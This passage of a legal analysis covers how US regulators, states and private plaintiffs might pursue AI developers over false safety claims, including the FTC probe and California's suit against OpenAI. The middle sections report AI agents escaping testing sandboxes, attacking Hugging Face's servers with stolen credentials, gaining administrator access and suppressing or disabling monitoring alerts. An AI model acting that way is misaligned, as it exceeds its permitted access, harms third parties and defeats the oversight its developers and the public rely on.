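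The developer's best argument is that its claims about catastrophic risk are not material, because customers cannot protect themselves from a catastrophe by buying a different chatbot. A customer who refuses to use a model that can help design a bioweapon is exposed to the same attack as one who subscribes. Safety claims are normally material because buyers can reduce their own risk by choosing a safer product, such as a safer car.

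People care about what their money supports as well as how well a product works. The FTC polices false "Made in USA" labels even when the imported product works equally well, and its guidance on environmental marketing covers benefits that go mostly to people other than the buyer. By the same reasoning, a developer's promise not to release a model with dangerous biological capabilities could matter to a buyer who does not want to fund such models.

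There is some evidence that the public cares about control of AI, but it does not settle whether a false safety claim is material to buyers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can want the government to act without changing which chatbot they use. A survey comparing buyers' responses to a sales page with and without the false safety claim would be better evidence of materiality.

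The privacy analogy works best for claims about risks to the customer. A company that connects an AI agent to its own email and payment systems has an obvious interest in whether the agent obeys its limits. If the developer falsely told that company it monitored every agent test and had never seen an agent escape, the FTC could easily show materiality. Materiality would be harder to show for a false claim about a bioweapons threshold made only in a long technical document. The state frontier AI laws avoid this problem because they do not require the false statement to affect a purchase.

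### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported that their agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyse such incidents.

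On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An unnamed source cited in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, said each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands on the record but declined to say more about the investigation.

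If that description is accurate, the FTC is collecting both the safety claims and the records needed to test them, which a deception case would require. For example, a June sales brochure might say that agents run only in sealed environments, and an incident log from the same month could show whether they did. But the request does not prove that the FTC has settled on a deception case. Agencies often ask for marketing material early on, and the documents about security and privacy could equally support an unfairness case over data protection.

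On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming the companies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. As of 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

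The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for what their agents do. In a speech on 25 September, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own and said that audit trails showed them following instructions. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he also suggested the FTC could pursue AI developers using the power it has over companies that hide data breaches. That theory would apply more easily to a company that concealed an agent's escape than to one that published an overconfident safety framework.

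Earlier, however, Ferguson dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, saying that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. Moriarty, who advised Ferguson's predecessor, compares the case with state complaints alleging that Snap called the chatbot safe for children when it gave them dangerous advice. The federal complaint never became public, so it is unclear whether Ferguson objected to a similar false advertising claim or to something else.

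### The proposed policy statement on AI accuracy

While investigating safety incidents, the FTC was also trying to extend its deception test to political bias in AI. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy", which President Trump had ordered it to write in December 2025. The FTC voted 2–0 to seek public comments, due by 31 July.

In its proposal, the FTC assumes that AI companies tell customers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer possible. The agency says a developer may deceive those customers if it secretly trains a model to serve an ideological goal instead. The developer could avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a notice buried in the terms of service might not be enough. Errors caused by technical limits would not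 count as deception, although a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen.

Sayyed accepts that AI companies must tell the truth about their products but argues that the FTC has read far too much into their slogans. He considers phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery and says the FTC needs evidence of what consumers took them to mean. He also objects that many questions, unlike the boiling point of water, have no single accurate answer, so no agency can establish, for example, the correct advice about a marriage. Free-speech groups go further. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and they want the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

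The proposal's broad reading of implied claims could nevertheless help a future FTC bring safety cases. Moriarty notes that the same reasoning would cover other things users reasonably expect, such as reasonable security for their data. A regulator could also argue that calling a model "safe for business" implies that someone tested it for business use. The FTC would still need to identify words or conduct from which consumers could infer the claim, because the International Harvester decision prevents it from treating silence alone as deception.

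The FTC also claims that federal law may displace state laws that push developers to alter their models' answers. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that steering a model away from what consumers expect may deceive them, even if the company does it to comply with state law. A state law that forced a company to deceive its customers would conflict with Section 5 and, on the FTC's theory, give way to it.

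Critics reply that a company can obey both laws by adjusting its model and telling customers it has done so. ICLE supports a uniform national policy on AI but knows of no state AI law that makes complying with the FTC Act impossible. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC could still argue that a state law is an obstacle to federal policy if the law makes hidden steering more likely. A court would decide that question and would probably give little weight to a non-binding policy statement. After the comment period closed, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the FTC had not finalised the proposal or said when it might.

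Even a final version of the FTC's proposal would pose little direct threat to the false-statement bans in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require developers to tell the truth about their models, not to make the models' answers less accurate. A developer might argue that its framework steers the model away from what users ask for by requiring it to block some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But the proposal exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity, and a developer that publishes its safeguards has already made part of the disclosure the FTC wants.

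## What do the state lawsuits against OpenAI allege?

While the FTC was still collecting documents, at least ten states sued OpenAI: Florida in June 2026, eight more in October, and California on 16 November. All accuse the company of misleading people about safety. California's suit is mainly about how OpenAI tests unreleased models, while the others are mainly about whether ChatGPT is safe to use.

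### California's Unfair Competition Law

California sued under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can win by proving any one of these. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge decides UCL cases without a jury, even when the state seeks penalties.

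To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state must show that the practice is likely to deceive members of the public. It doesn't have to prove knowledge, reliance or loss, which common-law fraud requires. In 2022, for example, a California appeals court upheld most of a judgment against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, without requiring the state to identify anyone the company had deceived.

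To prove an unlawful practice, the state must show that the company broke another law, which can be almost any statute or regulation. The state must prove every element of that violation. California's computer crime statute, for example, prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. A prosecutor who applied it to the Hugging Face attack would have to show that OpenAI itself acted knowingly, which would be difficult if no employee knew what the agents were doing.

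The meaning of "unfair" is less settled. In 1999 the California Supreme Court defined it for disputes between competitors but not for consumer cases, and appeals courts have since used several tests. Some courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, some ask whether the practice violates a policy found in a specific law, and some use the FTC's test for unfair practices. None of these tests requires a false statement, so the state could use them against a developer that tested dangerous models carelessly and said nothing about it.

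Unlike SB 53, the UCL has no good-faith exception for statements. SB 53 exempts honest and reasonable statements only from its own bans, and it expressly preserves duties under other laws. This weakens the argument a developer might make that such statements are also lawful under the UCL because California courts protect conduct that another statute clearly permits.

### The assurances about monitoring and test environments

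According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges in its UCL claim that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls.

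California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly, including during experimental tests. He contrasts this with the company's own account of what happened in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it, days later. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

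These facts are strong evidence of poor monitoring, but whether they make the assurance misleading depends on its exact wording. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the research group METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If OpenAI had an automated monitor running throughout, it could say that its oversight was literally constant. Most readers would still expect constant oversight to catch hundreds of agents attacking another company, so the state could argue that the phrase misled them.

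Bonta also alleges that OpenAI described its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests models, as strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing real damage. In July, the agents broke out. The Associated Press reports that, according to OpenAI, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to access Hugging Face's servers. That account does not explain how they got out of the sandbox.

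OpenAI could reply that an escape in July does not prove that its May statement was false. The state therefore needs evidence that the sandbox was already weak when OpenAI praised it. The state alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack, and that in June the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. If OpenAI repeated its assurance after the first escape, having missed the signs would not by itself be a defense under the UCL.

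OpenAI also gave a broader assurance that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development. Bonta alleges that the company builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. There can be a good reason for this, because testers can't measure how well a model would carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. But the assurance could mislead anyone who did not know that OpenAI tested models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI might answer that the sandbox and the monitoring were its safeguards at that stage, and the case would then depend on how well those worked.

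Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This would support the deception claim only if the company had said publicly that it followed them.

### The "over 80" losses of control

The complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. According to NPR, the state says this is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found on their own. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest 80 similar attacks.

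Some of the incidents the state describes were serious. It alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into or attacked databases of code that many applications depend on, as well as foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. It also alleges that a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The total is weak evidence of deception until the state can date the incidents and compare them with OpenAI's statements. A company that advertised secure sandboxes after losing control of agents dozens of times would be in a far worse position than one that made the same claim before any agent had escaped. The total also depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which might include both an agent opening a forbidden web page and an agent taking over a server.

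Bonta also cites two later disclosures. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures support the state's request for a court order because they suggest that the problem has continued, and they could undermine any reassurances OpenAI has given about monitoring since. Neither disclosure by itself shows that an assurance from before July was false.

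### The dispute over the subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that the company answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

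Withholding documents from an investigator is different from deceiving consumers, but it makes deception harder to prove. The state pleads its facts on "information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that it believes them without claiming direct knowledge. To show that an assurance was false when OpenAI gave it, the state will probably need monitoring logs and incident reports from that time. Now that it has sued, it can demand these records through pre-trial discovery, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses a valid demand.

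### What California wants the court to order

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, so the total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. It also seeks injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the misconduct. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, reports that Bonta wants court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. The complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, and the UCL does not provide for damages, although NPR reports that the state is seeking monetary damages.

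A court could forbid OpenAI to repeat a misleading assurance, but the company could comply by saying less, without changing its tests. The state's allegations about conduct could lead to an order that does more for safety. They include a separate claim, not dependent on what the company said, that its testing is a public nuisance (a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people).

### OpenAI's reply

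OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour by its models. He said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

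OpenAI's reply mostly describes what the company did after the attack. It might persuade a judge to order less or impose a smaller penalty, but being open in August does not make an assurance from May true. The reply also conflicts with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, although both could be partly right, since a company can publish a lot and still withhold what an investigator asks for.

OpenAI's own statements about the attack may help the state. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that "without proper safeguards" highly capable agents can work around technical controls. Bonta could present this as an admission that proper safeguards were missing in July. OpenAI could answer that it was warning the whole industry about a risk, not conceding that its earlier assurances were false.

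As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on either of California's claims. OpenAI may respond with a demurrer, a request to dismiss the case on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, would not show that it broke the law. If the judge rejected the demurrer, the case would continue, but the judge would not have found that OpenAI misled anyone.

### The eight October lawsuits over ChatGPT

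On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they filed separately but coordinated their suits and used the same counsel, and the complaints share large identical passages. Each state court applies its own state's laws, so OpenAI could win in Iowa and lose in Kansas on nearly the same allegations.

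The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a safe tool suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. They say the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of knowingly misleading the public. The complaints mention AI cybersecurity incidents too, but mainly as further evidence of how the company manages risk.

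The suits rely on state consumer-protection laws, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). The main laws of this kind are the Consumer Fraud Acts of Arizona and Iowa, the Consumer Protection Acts of Idaho, Kansas and Nebraska, Arkansas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Montana's Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Act, and West Virginia's Consumer Credit and Protection Act. The Arizona and Iowa laws fit a complaint about undisclosed risks because they expressly forbid a business to conceal a material fact when selling or advertising something if it intends others to rely on the concealment, even if no one is misled.

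Materiality should be easier to prove in these cases than in California's, because a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT would care more about its safety for teenagers than about how OpenAI isolates its experimental models.

The states will find it harder to prove that the safety claims were false. One dangerous conversation doesn't show that a widely used product is unsafe, because few people take "safe" to mean that nothing ever goes wrong. The states would have a stronger case if they had internal data showing how often ChatGPT's safeguards failed, and proof that OpenAI knew this while promoting the product. The complaints also refer to wrongful-death suits by users' families, but Mint notes that those allegations do not establish liability by themselves.

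Pusateri replied that no system is perfect, that OpenAI had introduced protections for young users, and that it would keep improving measures such as parental controls and break reminders. His reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI did nothing to protect children, but a weaker defence of an advertisement promising "always-on" protections, the wording that Florida disputes in its earlier suit.

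The eight states want civil penalties, damages, and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want orders that would change how ChatGPT interacts with young people and stop OpenAI from making misleading safety claims. Some want the company to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. As of 15 October, the states had not proved any of their allegations in court, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

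One of the states' demands goes well beyond ChatGPT. Geo News reports that they want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge would probably hesitate to order that in a case about misleading consumers. The order would also be as vague as the FTC's order against LabMD.

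## Who may sue over a false safety statement?

Only a state attorney general can collect the penalties in California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and its New York counterpart. Anyone else who wants to sue over a false safety statement needs a different law. In California, the obvious choice is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets private plaintiffs enforce many statutes that give them no right to sue, but only if they lost money or property because of the violation. Few people lose money because of a false claim about catastrophic risk, so this requirement excludes more plaintiffs than anything in SB 53 does.

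### The enforcement clauses

Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, the civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". This clause limits who may sue for that penalty but doesn't mention other remedies, such as a court order to stop repeating a false claim. New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), is broader. It provides that nothing in the act creates a private right of action, meaning a right for private people or companies to sue under the statute.

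SB 53 lets one group of private plaintiffs sue, the safety employees it protects from retaliation for reporting violations. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). An outside tester who saw a developer misreport the results of a bioweapons test would therefore not be covered.

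### What an attorney general can obtain before suing

California's Attorney General can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from a company before filing a case, without showing that it probably broke the law. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that such a subpoena is valid if the state has authority to investigate the subject, the demand is specific enough and the information is reasonably relevant. If the company refuses, the Attorney General can ask a judge to order it to comply.

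SB 53 gives the Attorney General access to some evidence that would be unavailable in an ordinary consumer case. Developers must keep unredacted copies, so the Attorney General can subpoena a passage that a company redacted from its system card. Employees can also report violations through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. But the confidential summaries of risk from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a state lawyer who wants to compare a summary with the company's public claims would qualify.

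A subpoena can also produce very little. By Attorney General Rob Bonta's account, OpenAI answered his largely with public information.

### Staff, expertise and politics

The office that enforces SB 53 is small compared with the companies it oversees. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill estimated the state Department of Justice's ongoing costs at about $2 million a year, for eight staff and outside consultants. The eight would include attorneys, legal secretaries and IT specialists, and the department would have to review incident reports as well as investigate violations. A large frontier developer, by definition, has annual revenue at least 250 times that budget.

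The department said it could not cover the cost without new money. It later sought $4.3 million for several new mandates, including SB 53. GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that hiring would begin only once the state approved the funding. The department expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants.

The Attorney General can move lawyers from other work to an important case. The department is large, with 6,185 positions in the proposed 2025–26 budget (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2025). It is harder to find people who can read an agent's logs and judge whether "constant oversight" was a fair description. A separate bill, SB 69, proposed a dedicated AI team within the department, which another California Legislature analysis estimated would need 28 staff and cost $7 million a year.

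Politics also affects which cases the state brings. According to testimony to legislators transcribed by CalMatters, the Attorney General is independently elected and has broad discretion over what to investigate and how to litigate. That independence helps if a governor wants to protect a local industry, but it also means that nobody can force an unwilling Attorney General to seek the SB 53 penalty.

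SB 53 reserves its own penalty for the Attorney General, but district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue under the UCL and seek its penalties. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to seek relief for violations outside his own county. A district attorney could therefore use the UCL against a false safety claim published across California.

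### How private plaintiffs borrow other statutes

Private plaintiffs use the UCL's ban on unlawful practices to sue over violations of other statutes. In the leading case, *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a private organisation sued supermarkets for selling cigarettes to children. Only prosecutors could enforce the criminal statute against such sales. The California Supreme Court allowed the suit because the organisation was suing under the UCL and did not need a right to sue under the criminal statute.

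The court went further in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). The plaintiffs alleged that the bank had failed to give them disclosures required by the federal Truth in Savings Act. Congress had repealed the act's private right of action but kept a clause preserving consistent state laws. The court held that the plaintiffs could sue under the UCL.

The main exception applies when another law bars the private suit. In *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988), the court held that private plaintiffs could not sue insurers under the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act. Plaintiffs cannot avoid that decision by relabelling the same claim, but they can still sue if the insurer's conduct was wrongful for an independent reason. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), a policyholder alleged that her insurer had advertised prompt payment while intending to underpay valid claims. The court let her proceed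 because false advertising violates the UCL whether or not it also violates insurance law. By the same reasoning, a customer misled by a developer could sue over the deception itself even if a court barred private claims based on SB 53.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004 anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing many small businesses over technical violations and demanding quick settlements. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are suing over.

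A buyer can sue over a small loss. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or were made partly with foreign labour. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that the buyers had lost money if they would not have bought them without the label. A business could make the same argument if it paid for a model because the developer falsely claimed that outside experts had tested it.

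The plaintiff must also have relied on the claim. *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) eased this requirement by holding that a misleading statement need not be the only reason for the purchase and that, in a class action, only the named plaintiffs must prove reliance. But at least one named plaintiff must have seen the claim or been exposed to a long advertising campaign that repeated it. A buyer could plausibly have seen a slogan on a sales page, but is much less likely to have seen a sentence on page 140 of a system card.

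Many people with good reason to care about a false statement therefore cannot sue. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic but has never bought the model has lost nothing. Someone who uses only the free version of a chatbot will also struggle to show a loss. Those who can sue may win a court order and get their money back, but private plaintiffs cannot recover damages or civil penalties under the UCL.

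Competitors and investors can sue under other laws. A developer that loses sales because a rival falsely advertises its safety testing can sue the rival under the federal Lanham Act. Investors can sue over material falsehoods in the registration statement for a share offering, usually without proving that the company knew of them. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026, so its descriptions of its own risks could eventually be subject to this stricter standard.

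### Does SB 53 block private claims under the UCL?

A developer's best textual argument rests on the word "only" in the penalty clause. The developer could also argue that because legislators expressly created a private suit for employees, they must have meant to deny one to everyone else.

Neither point fits the California cases well. A UCL plaintiff does not seek the SB 53 penalty, so the clause reserving it matters little to a request for an injunction or a refund. Under *Rose*, a statute can lack a private right of action without barring a UCL claim. SB 53 also has a clause similar to the one that mattered in *Rose*: its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The right to sue over unlawful business practices is much older than SB 53, and courts have long applied it to new statutes, which weakens any argument a developer might make that nobody had an existing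 right to enforce duties created in 2025.

California's lawmakers closed this route in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which provides that nothing in it may "serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law." SB 53 contains no such provision, so a court following these precedents should let a customer with a genuine loss base a UCL claim on SB 53's ban on false statements.

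New York courts are less willing to let plaintiffs use one statute to enforce another. Section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's general consumer-protection law, lets injured people sue over deceptive practices. But in *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), the state's highest court refused to let furniture buyers use it to enforce a separate statute with no private right of action. A New York customer would have to show that the safety claim was deceptive under section 349 itself, which should be possible if the claim was false and material and the customer suffered some injury.

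### The advocacy groups' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The groups, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to halt the development of more capable AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case.

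The groups want an injunction that would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that they also want to stop work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight. Florida's narrower motion, filed in September, asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight and was still pending when the groups sued, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

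The groups' theory relies on the companies' own warnings rather than on a false safety statement, so a developer that had kept its fears private would have given them less to quote. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by collecting these warnings and treats them as true. For instance, it quotes Anthropic's amended registration statement on harm so great that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite it. The groups argue that companies that believe this should not build the systems.

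Athrappully reports that the groups accuse the companies of violating California policies on safe frontier AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. The first accusation probably draws on SB 53, whose findings call for developers to take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risk. If so, the groups are citing SB 53 as evidence of state policy on careful development, not enforcing its ban on false statements.

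The nuisance theory faces an additional difficulty because California law lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it caused that person a special injury, different from the harm to the public at large. The companies will probably argue that the groups are using the UCL to avoid that rule.

To show that they lost money or property, the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the threat from each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court required the spending to serve the organisation's genuine, existing mission and excluded the cost of the lawsuit. Heat Initiative, which works on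 children's online safety, might show that its staff had to leave other projects to deal with AI agents. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, because responding to dangerous AI is its ordinary work.

Federal courts are stricter about when an organisation may sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot obtain standing merely by spending money to oppose a policy. That decision does not bind California courts applying the UCL.

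Even if the groups have standing, a judge may hesitate to grant the freeze they want on five companies' research. California courts can decline to issue UCL orders that would draw them into complex economic policy better left to legislators or regulators, and a research freeze may well be such an order. An order to correct one false sentence in a system card would not raise this problem.

### What Illinois and Texas suggest about private suits

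The biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas offer the best available comparison between private enforcement and enforcement by an attorney general alone. Both require a company to get consent before it captures certain identifiers, such as fingerprints or scans of facial geometry. Illinois lets individuals sue, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

| | Illinois (2008 law) | Texas (2009 law) |
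|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Any person whose rights the company violated | Attorney general only |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Penalty of up to $25,000 |
| Cases | Well over 1,000 | First suit in 2022 |
| Largest results | Facebook, $650 million; Google, $100 million; TikTok, $92 million | Meta, $1.4 billion; Google, $1.375 billion, which also settled other privacy claims |
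| Who received the money | Affected people and their lawyers | The state |

Private plaintiffs in Illinois sued Facebook over its photo-tagging feature in 2015. The company had already settled when Texas brought its first case under its own law, against Facebook's parent Meta, in 2022. By then Facebook had also announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the Illinois case was probably only part of the reason.

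The private suits also reached many businesses that posed little danger. Many were against employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, even though the hamburger chain White Castle had warned that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers under that reading. The company later settled for about $9.4 million. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

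Texas obtained more money from two companies than Illinois plaintiffs did from the three in the table. Its law also affected companies before anyone enforced it. In 2018, Google withheld an app feature that matched selfies to paintings from being used in Texas and Illinois. An attorney general who can credibly threaten a large penalty can therefore deter some conduct with few cases. But Texas took 13 years to bring its first case, and a false claim about a frontier model could be obsolete long before then.

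Private suits over safety statements in California would probably be far fewer than the biometric privacy suits in Illinois. Illinois law lets each plaintiff claim a fixed sum, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. The UCL requires a loss, and the only money plaintiffs can recover is a refund, so lawyers have much less to gain. Lawyers would also tend to sue over statements that many customers saw before paying, and these are rarely the statements about catastrophic risk that SB 53 targets.

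California combines public and private enforcement in Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals. A private enforcer must give prosecutors 60 days' notice and may sue only if none of them is already pursuing the violation. The enforcer keeps a quarter of any civil penalty and doesn't have to show a personal loss. Legislators could adopt the same procedure for false statements about catastrophic risk, which would let outsiders act when an attorney general will not. But many businesses respond to Proposition 65 by posting warnings on products that pose almost no risk.

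## When is a safety claim only opinion, prediction or sales talk?

Whoever brings the case, a developer will probably first argue that its statement was puffery, an honest opinion or a claim about the future. American courts developed much of this law in suits by investors who accused companies of inflating their share price with false statements. Several of those companies had praised their own safety before a mine explosion or an oil spill, so the rulings are a reasonable guide to how a judge might read an AI developer's safety claims.

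### Why "we take safety seriously" is usually puffery

A court can't check a company's claim that it takes safety seriously, and a careful buyer or investor would not rely on it. In one case, investors accused Ford of concealing the dangers of Explorer vehicles fitted with a certain make of tyre. The federal appeals court described puffery as optimism "not capable of objective verification", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It treated even Ford's claim to be a worldwide leader in automotive safety as puffery.

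Courts usually treat ethics codes the same way. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its code by hiding a relationship with a contractor. Investors sued because the company had promoted the code while he was breaking it. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court called such a code "inherently aspirational", meaning that it sets out how staff should behave without promising that they always will. A developer could make the same argument about its frontier AI framework, but it would be weaker because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, and readers may fairly assume that they do.

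In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Judge Cabranes (2019) rejected a suit against a health insurer on similar grounds. Cigna had written that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme, and had referred to acting with integrity in its ethics code. Between April 2014 and December 2015 the regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices of violations, and in January 2016 it barred the company from enrolling new Medicare patients. The court held that no reasonable investor would have read such general statements as an assurance that Cigna was complying. Cigna had also accompanied them with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

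Cabranes contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar manufacturer that had described its pollution controls in detail. It told investors that it had installed particular equipment, that environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day, and that the authorities had imposed no penalties for pollution. Investors could sue over that description. By the same reasoning, "we have policies for monitoring our agents" is probably puffery, while "a team watches our agents 24 hours a day" is not.

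Some courts have protected fairly concrete language too. In a suit against Plains All American Pipeline after a May 2015 oil spill, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the company's "commitment to safety", its goals and its outlines of procedures as "corporate cheerleading", according to Shearman & Sterling's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Action*. The firm's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Class Action* reports that in 2018 a Texas judge rejected all but one of the challenged statements about the safety of Anadarko's gas wells. These rulings would help AI developers, because much of a typical safety framework is an outline of procedures.

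### When a vague claim becomes actionable

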